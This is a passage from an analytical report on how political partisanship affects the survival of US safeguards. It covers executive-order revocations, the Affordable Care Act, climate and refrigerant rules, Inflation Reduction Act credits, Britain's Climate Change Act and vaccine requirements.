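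He was right about the CHIPS Act, at least for the first year. The Washington Times (2026) reported in January that the act and Biden's infrastructure law remained untouched. The clean-energy subsidies did worse. The budget law of July 2025 repealed three tax credits for electric vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025).

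The same Congress was much harder on agency rules. In 2025 Trump signed 22 resolutions cancelling rules under the Congressional Review Act, nearly a third of the 72 public laws that the National Archives' *119th Congress* page lists for the first session. Neither those resolutions nor the budget law needed 60 votes in the Senate, whereas an ordinary bill to repeal the CHIPS Act would have. Ragusa's forecast concerned statutes, so the cancelled rules don't contradict it. But they suggest that a new majority's choice of targets depends a good deal on which ones it has the votes to overturn.

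### Executive orders

Most executive orders outlive a change of party, even though a president can revoke a predecessor's orders without a vote. This suggests that party hostility alone is not usually enough to end a policy. Of the orders that presidents issued between 1949 and 2013, later orders altered half in some way and revoked 31%, according to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*. In their first year in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's.

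Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to the executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. How long an order lasted depended on both its fixed characteristics and the political climate it later faced. Not every revocation is political. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, which his White House described as obsolete or inactive. These made up nearly a quarter of the revocations in Thrower's data, and the results change depending on whether they are included. An order that has never been revoked may also have served its purpose decades ago, so its longevity is poor evidence that anyone still follows it.

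*Between Two Fires* finds that presidents alter fewer existing orders when they face a hostile or cohesive Congress or have low public approval. Both restraints are strongest for the largest changes, including outright revocation. An unpopular president may therefore hesitate to change an order. But most people could not name a particular order, and a president's general approval rating does not measure public attachment to one.

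Trump's second term broke with the earlier pattern. He rescinded nearly 80 of Biden's executive actions on his first day and another 19 in March 2025, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). By the end of the first year, he had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders, or 64%, by The Washington Times' count. Axios' *Tracking Trump's executive actions by category* (2025) notes that the revocations included Biden's safeguards for artificial intelligence.

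Trump was president both times, and an order was just as easy to revoke in 2017 as in 2025, so ease of removal can't explain the jump from 11 revocations to about a hundred. Stronger political coding might explain it, if Biden's orders had become more recognisable as partisan symbols. Other possible explanations are better preparation, a larger stock of orders issued to reverse Trump's own, and Trump's personal rivalry with Biden. Revocation totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

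The Mexico City policy shows more clearly what happens when a politically coded policy depends on a president's signature. Reagan introduced it to bar American aid to foreign organisations that provided or promoted abortion. Every Democratic president since has revoked it, and every Republican president who followed a Democrat has restored it. Neither side needs new evidence or a new law to do this, and both can use the reversal to please supporters quickly. Because the policy is so easy to revoke and restore, it is fragile in any given year but has never disappeared permanently.

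### How a policy makes its own defenders

Statutes that pay benefits are protected by policy feedback, which most orders lack. Scholars often credit this process with Medicare's survival. It works in two main ways. A policy gives people money or services that they will want to keep, and it teaches them what to expect from government. The effect should be strongest when the policy is in danger, because people generally mind losing a benefit more than they enjoyed gaining it. When the Reagan administration proposed cuts to Social Security in the early 1980s, older Americans mobilised to stop them.

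Much of this theory dates from when the parties were closer together. In *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool*, Galvin and Thurston doubt that politicians can count on it. Many people don't know which benefits they receive from the government, let alone which party to thank. After the 2009 economic stimulus, which included tax cuts for 95% of workers, almost two-thirds of respondents to a Pew survey did not believe it had created jobs. Even among Democrats, only 51% thought it had. A policy can also alienate the people it serves, as some welfare programmes have by treating them badly.

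A policy's supporters tend not to become loyal to the party behind it. Social Security, for example, is popular with older people of both parties. Galvin and Thurston see a trade-off in which policies with the broadest support do little for a party, while those more closely associated with one party may be more vulnerable to cuts. That idea is close to the hypothesis that political coding makes safeguards a target. But they base it on their reading of cases and other people's research, and did not measure how closely policies were associated with a party or test whether this affected the policies' survival.

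### The threat to the Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act (ACA), the health insurance law that Obama signed in 2010, is the best-studied case of a heavily coded policy under attack. It subsidised insurance, let states extend Medicaid to more people on low incomes and barred insurers from refusing customers with existing illnesses. The House voted more than 50 times to repeal it, often while Obama was still in office to veto the result. Symbolic votes like these may be one reason so few repeal bills become law. After the 2016 election, repeal became a real possibility, and in 2017 the Senate came within one vote of removing critical parts of the law.

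*Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* (Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu, 2023) uses a panel study that was already under way when this happened. The researchers first interviewed 1,200 adults in autumn 2010, 1,000 from a national random sample and 200 more from low-income households. They asked the same people the same questions again in 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018. This shows how individuals changed their minds, whereas a change across ordinary polls may only mean that different people answered. In 2018, 691 of the original group took part. By 2016, 38% of people who disliked the law in 2010 had dropped out, compared with 34% of those who liked it, and the researchers used weights to adjust for such differences.

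Respondents rated the law from 1 to 9. In the simplest version of the model, estimated support was about 0.4 points higher in 2018 than before, after allowing for each person's earlier rating and other characteristics. Republicans' ratings rose the most. Strong Republicans' predicted rating went from around 3 to around 4, while strong Democrats' was already about 6. In the fullest version, the estimated gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats shrank by roughly a fifth, from 2.7 points to 2.2.

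The threat seems to have raised support partly by making people notice what they had. Support rose more among people with incomes below $35,000 than among others. It also rose most among those who had said the law did not affect their own access to care. By 2018 their support was close to that of people who said they had benefited a great deal.

Partisans also changed how much weight they gave the issue when voting. Before 2018, health care mattered about equally to strong Democrats and strong Republicans in choosing candidates. In 2018 strong Democrats rated its importance an estimated 0.8 points or so higher on a five-point scale, because Democrats cared more than before and Republicans less. So the attack mobilised the party that identified with the law and somewhat weakened the opposition's motivation. This supports the idea that political coding creates defenders, though they mobilised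 only in response to a credible threat and not during the earlier years of party conflict.

The study's weak point is that it measures the threat only by whether the interview took place in 2018. Anything else that was different about health policy that year could have produced the same result. For instance, Congress had voted in December 2017 to abolish the penalty for going without insurance, and some Republicans may have warmed to the law because it would no longer fine them. Mettler and colleagues found no substantial shift in opinion on Social Security spending or immigration after the 2016 election, which makes a general change of mood under Trump less likely but can't rule out a cause specific to health care.

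The repeal attempt failed in 2017, between the fourth and fifth waves of interviews, so opinion in autumn 2018 cannot show what moved senators the year before. Galvin and Thurston cite research that credits the law's resilience more to hospitals, doctors and insurers than to a mass movement of patients. Both groups may have mattered. *Stability and policy threats* (2024), a study of opinion after a decade of the ACA, found that partisanship and perceptions of race were still shaping the law's politics even after the threat of repeal.

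The law's later history shows how much its defenders depended on the legal default. Congress ended the penalty for going uninsured by setting it at $0, as it later did with the fuel economy fines, and left the rest of the ACA in place. Democrats temporarily increased the law's insurance subsidies in 2021, and in 2022 they extended the increase until the end of 2025. Senate Democrats tried to win another extension by withholding their votes from a funding bill. The government shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025, but the increase still expired on schedule, leaving the original, smaller subsidies in place.

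Popular support had helped make the core of the law hard to repeal when opponents needed a majority to act, but it could not save an increase that would expire unless supporters found a majority to renew it. Ragusa notes that Congress can undo a programme by failing to renew it. For a safeguard with an expiry date, this is probably a greater danger than repeal.

Most safeguards are unlikely to be rescued in the same way. Mettler and colleagues stress that the ACA combined a basic need with an extraordinarily visible party fight. More often, they write, organised interests get taxes and regulations reversed quietly during technical implementation work, as happened to some of the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis. The public does not notice, so there is no backlash. A party label might help here by making the threat newsworthy, but only if people believe they have something to lose.

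### Separating coding from everything else

None of these studies isolates the effect of political coding on survival. Coded policies also tend to differ from obscure ones in cost, visibility, legal instrument and margin of passage, and each of these can affect survival on its own.

A second invented example shows how a simple comparison of coded and uncoded rules could mislead. Suppose that expensive rules face a 6% yearly risk of repeal and cheap ones 2%, and that coding has no effect. Suppose also that three-quarters of coded rules are expensive, compared with a quarter of uncoded ones, because parties seldom fight over minor rules. The average yearly risk would be 5% for coded rules and 3% for uncoded ones, and a researcher who ignored cost would wrongly conclude that coding raises the risk of repeal. If coded policies were instead more likely to be statutes, which are hard to repeal,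 ignoring that difference could make coding appear to protect them.

Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that researchers can measure. Cost estimates for rules are often disputed, possibly along party lines. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A policy may come under attack because it is politically coded, but the attack can also create or deepen the coding, as years of repeal votes presumably did for the ACA. Politicians may also pick fights over laws that already looked weak before they became politically coded.

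These collections fit the question poorly. Federal domestic programmes are not a random sample of safeguards, and a list of repeals that newspapers considered major will contain more famous laws than obscure ones. Most of these records also track legal endings, so the fuel economy standards would be counted as intact.

Few pairs of safeguards differ only in how partisan their reputation is, so the next best option is to compare one safeguard before and after it became associated with a party, while the text of the law stayed the same. Even then, the event that created the association, such as a new president's campaign or a sudden rise in costs, could have endangered the safeguard regardless of its partisan reputation.

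## Why did some environmental rules last while climate rules were reversed?

Environmental law contains a few pairs of safeguards similar enough to compare. The Reagan administration helped negotiate a treaty against gases that destroy the ozone layer, and Congress later applied the same approach to a family of greenhouse gases. George H. W. Bush signed a law that made power companies trade permits for the pollution behind acid rain. Both programmes are still law, but most federal limits on carbon dioxide, the main greenhouse gas, have failed in Congress or ended after the presidency changed parties.

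### Refrigerants under two kinds of law

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once widely used in refrigerators and hairspray. When scientists found that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, Reagan's officials disagreed about what to do. His interior secretary reportedly favored having people wear hats and sunglasses over negotiating a treaty. But the White House's economists concluded that preventing skin cancer was worth far more than a phase-out would cost, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986. The Senate approved the resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol, 83 to 0 in 1988.

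Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but can trap thousands of times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide. In 2015 Obama's EPA restricted some uses of HFCs under the part of the Clean Air Act that Congress had written to protect the ozone layer. Two years later, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears most challenges to national air rules, struck down the core of that policy. It held that EPA could not use that part of the Act to make companies replace gases that do not harm ozone.

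Congress then supplied the missing authority through the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which cuts the production and import of HFCs by 85% by 2036. Senators John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, sponsored the act, and Trump signed it in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill. American chemical companies had already developed replacements for HFCs, and an industry study forecast 33,000 new manufacturing jobs.

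The legal instrument and the coalition changed between 2015 and 2020, while the gases and their harm stayed the same. Trump's second administration proposed in 2025 to give supermarkets and some other users more time to switch equipment, but only Congress can change the AIM Act's overall schedule. The act also names the gases it covers, so the EPA does not need to make a separate finding that they are dangerous.

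HFC limits have faced some partisan opposition. In 2022, under President Biden, the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that covers HFCs. Republicans voted 27 to 21 against it, though some objected mainly to its lenient treatment of China.

Refrigerants are a weak comparison for carbon dioxide because a handful of companies made them, and several stood to profit from selling the replacements. Carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel throughout the economy, and coal mine owners have no substitute product to sell. Carbon limits would have been much harder to pass than refrigerant limits even if the parties had never taken sides on the climate.

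### The same market for two pollutants

Cap-and-trade had Republican support before it became associated with Democrats. George H. W. Bush campaigned on acid rain in 1988, and his administration worked with the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, on a market in sulphur dioxide permits. Each permit allowed a power plant to emit one ton, and companies that cut emissions cheaply could sell their spare permits. Congress adopted the scheme in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, by 401 votes to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. The main division was regional, between Midwestern states that burned high-sulphur coal and Northeastern states downwind of them.

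Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010. The permit market was partly responsible, but cheap rail transport of low-sulphur coal from Wyoming also helped. The market eventually stopped working after EPA under George W. Bush tried to tighten the limits by rule, courts objected, and later rules restricted trading between states. Permits that had cost more than $1,000 in late 2005 sold for less than a dollar at EPA's 2012 auction. The statute remains in force and the air is far cleaner, but stricter rules now do most to limit emissions.

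Senators John McCain, a Republican, and Joseph Lieberman, then a Democrat, proposed a similar market for greenhouse gases in 2003, but the Senate rejected it by 55 votes to 43. McCain still supported cap-and-trade when he ran for president in 2008. In June 2009, the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favor. Opponents were by then calling it "cap and tax". The Senate never voted on the bill.

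A mechanism can therefore change its party label without changing much in design. It is less clear that the label caused the bill's defeat. The Congressional Budget Office put the bill's net cost at $22 billion a year by 2020, several times that of the acid rain programme, and Congress considered it during a severe recession. Forty-four House Democrats voted against it, many from places that depended on coal or heavy industry. Their votes look more like the regional split of 1990 than an effect of party identity.

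### How the endangerment finding began

With no climate statute, later presidents had to regulate carbon dioxide under the Clean Air Act, most of which predates public concern about warming. Section 202(a) requires EPA to set standards for vehicle emissions that contribute to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Environmental groups petitioned EPA in 1999 to apply this requirement to greenhouse gases, and George W. Bush's administration refused.

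In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. EPA had to decide whether these gases endangered the public, and could not decline for unrelated policy reasons. That December, EPA staff emailed the White House a draft finding that the gases did endanger the public, but officials there reportedly would not open the email.

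Obama's EPA issued the endangerment finding in December 2009. It covered six gases or groups of gases, including carbon dioxide, methane and HFCs. The finding did not itself limit emissions, but it required EPA to set vehicle standards. Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* traces its later use in rules for power plants, oil and gas wells, and aircraft. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012, and Trump's first administration weakened rules that depended on it but left the finding in place.

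Under Trump's second administration, EPA proposed to rescind the endangerment finding itself in August 2025 and signed the final rule on 12 February 2026. The rule also repealed every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks, back to model year 2012. According to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), manufacturers no longer have to measure or report these emissions, and the rule will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* notes that the rule did not affect limits on conventional pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, or the separate fuel economy standards.

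### The arguments for and against rescission

EPA now argues that section 202(a) covers only pollution with fairly direct local or regional effects. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the world's atmosphere, so on this reading Congress never authorised EPA to regulate it under that section. The agency adds that emissions from new American vehicles are too small a share of the total to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. It also relies on two Supreme Court decisions, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear authorisation from Congress for rules of great economic and political significance, and *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended judges' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

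The challengers reply that the Court settled the question of EPA's authority in 2007. The act's own definition of "welfare" includes effects on climate, which is hard to reconcile with a law concerned only with local harm. They can also use the 2007 decision to answer the futility argument, because the Court observed that American transport alone produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide and that agencies usually deal with large problems a step at a time. *Loper Bright* doesn't clearly favour EPA either, because judges owe no more deference to the agency's new reading of the act than they did to the old one.

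The scientific dispute is no longer a major part of the case. EPA's 2025 proposal drew on a report by the Climate Working Group, five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited to criticise mainstream climate research. The National Academies of Sciences responded that September that the evidence for the 2009 finding had become stronger. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Department of Energy had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership in its handling of the group, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline. EPA (2026) justified the final rule by saying it lacked authority, and chose not to finalise the proposal's other grounds.

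EPA's choice of argument affects what future governments can do. If EPA had argued only that the science was uncertain, a later administration could have reviewed the evidence and restored the finding. But if the courts agree that the Clean Air Act never gave EPA the power, as the Harvard programme notes, no future administration can regulate greenhouse gases under the act, and only Congress could reverse the change. The administration is trying to make the removal as hard to undo as a statute, even though it used a regulation, which a successor could normally replace in a few years.

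The strategy conflicts with the oil industry's long-standing argument that federal regulation of greenhouse gases leaves no room for lawsuits under state law. Boulder, Colorado, is seeking damages from Suncor and ExxonMobil, and the Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October 2026. The Justice Department supported the companies, arguing that letting such cases proceed would make state courts "supplant EPA as the primary domestic regulator", even though the EPA disclaims that role. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, suggested that officials were holding back the power-plant repeal to avoid drawing attention to the conflict, though they released it three weeks before the hearing.

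### Where the litigation stands

Health and environmental groups sued over the rescission on 18 February 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register, and 24 states followed in March. The repeal took effect on 20 April and has remained in force. The D.C. Circuit had not ruled by 19 November, when *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reviewed the pending cases.

The court has moved slowly. In April it set deadlines for preliminary motions and put off scheduling the main arguments. In July most of the challengers asked it to pause the case for 30 days because EPA had replaced the Climate Working Group's report with a new futility analysis that the public had never seen. The main briefs still had no schedule in mid-August, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation.

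Francis Menton, a lawyer who supports the repeal, suspects the challengers of stalling until a Democrat can take office in 2029 (*Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, 2026). He cannot show that this is their motive, but they do have an incentive to delay, since a new administration could stop defending the repeal. Delay might also help them avoid a hostile Supreme Court. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court, but three of the four dissenters are, according to *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*.

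### Four administrations of rules

Federal limits on carbon dioxide have changed with every change of party since Obama. The main steps were as follows.

| Administration | Power plants | Cars and trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2009–2017 | Agency rule (2015): the Clean Power Plan sets emission goals for states. The Supreme Court suspends it in 2016. | Agency rules (2010, 2012): limits for cars through model year 2025. |
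| Trump, 2017–2021 | Executive order (2017) begins a review. Agency rule (2019) substitutes modest efficiency upgrades. A court strikes it down in January 2021. | EPA withdraws California's permission to set its own limits (2019). Agency rule (2020) weakens the federal ones. |
| Biden, 2021–2025 | Agency rule (2024): coal plants that will run past 2038 must capture 90% of their carbon dioxide from 2032. | Agency rules (2021, 2024) tighten the limits. EPA restores California's permission (2022). |
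| Trump, from 2025 | Agency rule (September 2026) repeals most of the 2024 limits. EPA proposes to repeal the rest. | Congressional Review Act resolutions (2025) cancel three California waivers. Agency rule (February 2026) repeals all federal limits. |

Congress wrote none of these limits. Each president set them through agency rules, which the next president of the other party could replace the same way. Courts also restricted climate rules. After the Clean Power Plan had been abandoned, *West Virginia v. EPA* barred its approach of pushing companies to switch from coal to gas and renewables. No federal rule has yet forced an existing power plant to cut its carbon dioxide, because none lasted until its deadlines.

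The vehicle standards had a real effect for longer. Carmakers designed several generations of cars to meet them, and even the weaker 2020 rule required some improvement every year.

EPA now presents the repeals in openly partisan terms. Announcing the power-plant rule in September 2026, EPA (2026) quoted its head, Lee Zeldin, on the Obama and Biden administrations' "war on coal", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum spoke of the "Green New Scam". In its technical fact sheet, the agency described the 2024 limits as part of "the Democrats' war on America's natural resources". This shows that officials saw a political benefit in the label, but they might have repealed the rule anyway, because they also had a large economic objection. In the fact sheet, EPA (2026) estimated savings of up to $310 billion and argued that carbon capture was not available at the necessary scale. The Environmental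 Defense Fund projected 7.5 billion extra tonnes of carbon dioxide and as many as 84,000 premature deaths by 2047.

The standards that EPA has proposed to repeal next are a better test because they cost the industry little. They apply mainly to new and rebuilt plants, and EPA expects their repeal to save the whole industry $370 million over 20 years, or less than $20 million a year. An administration that cared only about cost would have little reason to repeal them.

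The administration has weakened mercury limits for many of the same power plants but has not eliminated them. In February 2026, EPA repealed Biden's stricter 2024 version, which EPA (2026) estimated would save $670 million. Plants must still meet the original 2012 standards (J. J. Keller, *EPA repeals stricter Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*, 2026). For carbon, the administration is trying to remove the underlying standards too.

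Political coding could explain why mercury and carbon rules were treated differently, since mercury is a much less partisan issue. Legal consistency could also explain it, because an agency that denies having authority over a pollutant can hardly keep a few inexpensive rules about it. EPA still accepts that it should regulate the kind of local harm mercury causes, and Congress listed mercury by name in the Clean Air Act. The administration has also challenged rules on conventional pollutants. It asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel Biden's tighter national limit on soot, but the court refused in June 2026, as Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reported.

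### Factories in Republican districts

Democrats hoped that the clean-energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 would create their own defenders, as policy feedback theory predicts. Research and advocacy groups estimated that roughly three-quarters or more of the announced investment was in districts with Republican members of Congress, which gave those members a reason to defend the credits. These districts had cheap land and, often, existing car plants.

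Some of those members asked their leadership not to repeal the credits wholesale. Eighteen House Republicans signed a letter in August 2024, and 21 signed a similar one in March 2025. The budget bill then combined cuts to the credits with tax cuts that nearly all Republicans wanted. It passed the House by 218 votes to 214 in July 2025. Only two Republicans voted no, so at least 19 of the 21 signatories voted for a bill that a handful of them could have stopped.

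| Credit | After the July 2025 budget law |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicles, new, used and commercial | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Home solar, insulation and heat pumps | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar power stations | Kept for projects begun by 4 July 2026 or finished by the end of 2027 |
| Clean hydrogen | Kept for projects begun before 2028, five years less than before |
| Batteries, nuclear and geothermal power | Mostly kept into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese involvement |
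| Carbon capture | Kept, with a higher rate for some uses |
| Clean fuels, such as ethanol | Extended by two years, to 2029 |
| Factories making clean-energy parts | Mostly kept, but wind parts lose the credit after 2027 |

Local benefits seem to have influenced which credits the party cut, even though they did not lead members to vote against the bill. The credit for factories, whose jobs were easiest to trace to Republican districts, survived largely intact. Republican senators from Iowa, Utah and Alaska also won extra time for wind and solar projects. Electric car buyers, who lived disproportionately in Democratic areas, lost their credit within three months.

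But wind farms are also concentrated in Republican states, and their credits fared badly. The surviving credits include those for nuclear power, ethanol and carbon capture, which Republicans had supported for years, while the main losers were the technologies that Trump attacked by name. The same party created all of these credits in the same law, so their fate depended less on who had created them than on each technology's political associations. Cost is a competing explanation, because cutting the credits for wind, solar and electric vehicles offered some of the largest savings. And a single vote on a huge bill can't show how members would have voted on each credit separately.

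Recipients with signed agreements had a somewhat stronger position. In March 2025 EPA tried to cancel grants from the act's Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund. On 4 August 2026 the full D.C. Circuit kept in place an order blocking the cancellation, and six judges agreed that EPA had probably acted unlawfully by ending grants over a policy disagreement. But Barry and Tigre (2026) report in *Climate Litigation Updates (August 31, 2026)* that the court left the money frozen until at least November. Most of the work the grants were meant to pay for therefore had to wait.

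### Britain's cross-party law

American climate rules never had broad support from both parties in Congress, so their record can't show whether such support would have saved them. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 had broad cross-party support. A Labour government introduced the bill, David Cameron's Conservatives had pressed for such a law, and the House of Commons gave the bill final approval by 463 votes to 3. The act set a legal target for 2050, required governments to adopt five-year limits on emissions, and created an independent committee to advise on them and report on progress.

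Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 has outlasted two changes of governing party, in 2010 and 2024. Theresa May's Conservative government strengthened its target in 2019, from an 80% cut to net zero, without a formal vote in the Commons. The law also worked in practice. The High Court twice ruled that Conservative ministers' plans for meeting the limits were inadequate, and by 2024 British emissions were about half their 1990 level, though coal and heavy industry had begun to decline long before the act.

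In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. She argued that it obliged ministers to put targets ahead of cheap energy and economic growth, and that Britain could protect the environment without it. Theresa May called the pledge a "catastrophic mistake". The Conservatives were by then losing voters to Reform UK, a party further to the right that rejects net zero. Cross-party support had lasted about as long as both main parties thought climate policy won them votes.

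The Climate Change Act is still in force because Labour won a large majority in 2024. But Britain has no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote threshold, and a government with a working majority in the Commons could repeal the act within a year or two. The AIM Act therefore looks safer, even though far more legislators voted willingly for the British law. Cross-party support at the start gave the Climate Change Act nearly two decades to change power stations and investment plans, but it did not bind politicians who entered Parliament later.

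New Zealand's experience is similar. Its parliament passed a net-zero law in 2019 by 119 votes to 1, with the support of the centre-right National Party. A National-led government weakened the law's methane target in 2025, and in August 2026 it banned damages claims against large emitters, which ended a landmark case before trial.

### What firms and states kept doing

Companies and states did not always change course when Washington did. The Clean Power Plan aimed to cut the power industry's carbon dioxide emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030. The plan never took effect, but the industry reached that target by about 2019 because gas, wind and solar had become cheaper than coal. The cut was good for the climate, but it doesn't show that the safeguard worked, since the companies would probably have done much the same without the plan.

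Carmakers' behaviour depended more on who was regulating them. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep cutting their cars' emissions faster than Trump's planned federal rule required. They wanted one predictable standard for the whole country, and about a third of the market followed California's rules. General Motors supported Trump in court but withdrew that support three weeks after he lost the 2020 election.

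The second Trump administration attacked that arrangement directly. Congress cancelled California's waivers, and in June 2026 the Justice Department sued the state's air regulator to stop it enforcing its limits on vehicles' carbon dioxide (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). California is contesting the loss of the waivers, but this time much of the industry opposes the state. A federal appeals court ruled in July 2026 that three trade groups for carmakers and dealers could join the case. Demand also fell after the tax credit ended, with electric cars dropping from about 10% of American new-car sales in the third quarter of 2025 to about 6% in the fourth. That December, Ford announced $19.5 billion in charges as it abandoned several electric models. The companies had invested expecting rules, subsidies and customers to continue, but they lost most of the rules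 and subsidies within a year.

State carbon markets have lasted better. Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican governor, signed the law behind California's market in 2006, and in 2025 the state extended the market to 2045. In 2024, about 62% of Washington State's voters rejected a proposal to repeal their state's market, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed a power company's constitutional challenge to it. Defenders with a solid majority in their state can evidently protect a politically coded safeguard from both state opponents and the federal government, at least where the state does not need federal permission.

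Climate rules have a worse record in closely divided states. New Jersey left the Northeastern states' carbon market under a Republican governor and rejoined under a Democrat. A Republican governor took Virginia out at the end of 2023. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, signed his state's withdrawal in November 2025 to end a budget stand-off that had lasted more than four months.

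## What did partisanship do to vaccine safeguards?

School vaccine requirements used to have support in both parties. For decades Mississippi and West Virginia, now two of the most Republican states, excused children from them only for medical reasons, and nearly every kindergartner there had the required shots. In 2019, the Pew Research Center found that 79% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats thought public schools should require vaccination. By 2023, support had fallen to 57% among Republicans and was 85% among Democrats.

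That gap opened in four years, mostly under a Democratic president. Its effect on the safeguard is harder to establish, because a child's vaccination depends on several separate decisions, and politicians have attacked only some of them.

### From the licence to the child

| Step | Who decides | What happens if this step weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Companies cannot sell the vaccine, or can sell it only for a narrower group |
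| Recommendation | The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on an advisory committee's vote | Insurers and federal programmes may no longer have to pay, and doctors lose a common schedule |
| Payment | Private insurers, and a federal programme for poorer and uninsured children | Parents face a bill, or clinics stop stocking the vaccine |
| School requirement | State legislatures and health departments | Parents lose a deadline for catching up |
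| Exemption | The same state bodies | The requirement stays, but more families can opt out |
| The family's decision | Parents, usually with a doctor | The child goes without, whatever the law requires |

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside experts founded in 1964. Its working groups review the evidence on a vaccine, and the members then debate and vote on recommendations in public. According to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), a recommendation affects insurance coverage as well as medical practice once the CDC adopts it. Since 1993 ACIP has also decided which vaccines are provided by the Vaccines for Children programme, which serves about half of American children.

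A health secretary who wants fewer vaccinations doesn't need any state to repeal its school requirement, because changing the federal recommendation can remove the free vaccines and official advice that help parents comply. Many state laws also referred to ACIP by name, so a federal change could alter state insurance rules or pharmacists' powers without any vote in the state.

### Hepatitis B, HPV and COVID-19

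ACIP recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991. States added it to their school requirements over the following decade, often through health departments, and few people outside medicine noticed. Infections among children and teenagers fell by about 99% between 1990 and 2019.

The HPV vaccine had a much more public start. The FDA licensed it in June 2006, and its manufacturer, Merck, lobbied states to require it for girls. In February 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered that it be required for girls entering sixth grade. Legislators overturned his order within months. Some objected to the expense or to Perry's ties with a Merck lobbyist, and religious conservatives objected to requiring girls to be vaccinated against a sexually transmitted virus. About two dozen states considered requirements that year, but only Virginia and the District of Columbia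 adopted them, both with generous opt-outs. Kahan blames this kind of publicity for the difference between the two vaccines.

The HPV dispute was largely among Republicans, so it didn't take a change of government to defeat the mandate. According to the CDC's national survey, a quarter of teenage girls had received at least one dose of the vaccine in 2007, and by 2024 about 78% of all teenagers had. Recommending and paying for the vaccine evidently achieved a good deal without compulsion. But about 91% of teenagers had received the booster against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough, which nearly every state requires. Doctors can give both vaccines at the same visit, so difficulty in getting to a clinic can't explain the gap.

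COVID-19 vaccines became partisan faster, even though a Republican administration had paid for their development. In November 2020, before any were available, Pew found that 69% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans intended to get one. In a September 2021 survey by the health research group KFF, 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose.

*Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters in Florida and Ohio During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) matched about 538,000 deaths to voter registration records and compared each party's death rate with the rate expected from earlier years, adjusting for age and county. The parties' excess death rates hardly differed before all adults could get a vaccine. Afterwards, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The study had no data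 on who had been vaccinated, and Republicans may also have taken fewer other precautions, but the timing suggests that vaccination accounts for much of the difference.

Most COVID-19 mandates ended while Democrats held the White House. The Supreme Court blocked the rule for large employers in January 2022. That December a Democratic Congress ordered the military to drop its requirement, and California abandoned its plan for schools in early 2023. Ending the mandates was defensible, because protection against infection had faded faster than officials had hoped, which weakened the argument that one person's vaccination protected everyone else.

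Obscurity may have protected the hepatitis B vaccine for 34 years, but the vaccine had few organised defenders among the public when new federal advisers turned to it in 2025. Comparing it with the other two vaccines can't isolate the effect of politics, because the three also differ in the age at which people receive them, the diseases they prevent and how new they were when the argument began.

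### Did the quarrel spread to other vaccines?

Several studies have looked at whether the fight over COVID-19 changed attitudes to other vaccines, an effect called spillover. *COVID-19 and Vaccine Hesitancy* (Fridman, Gershon and Gneezy, 2021) surveyed the same Americans repeatedly between March and August 2020. Republicans became less willing to get both a future COVID-19 vaccine and a flu shot, while Democrats changed little. No COVID-19 vaccine existed yet, so neither side effects nor mandates could have caused this.

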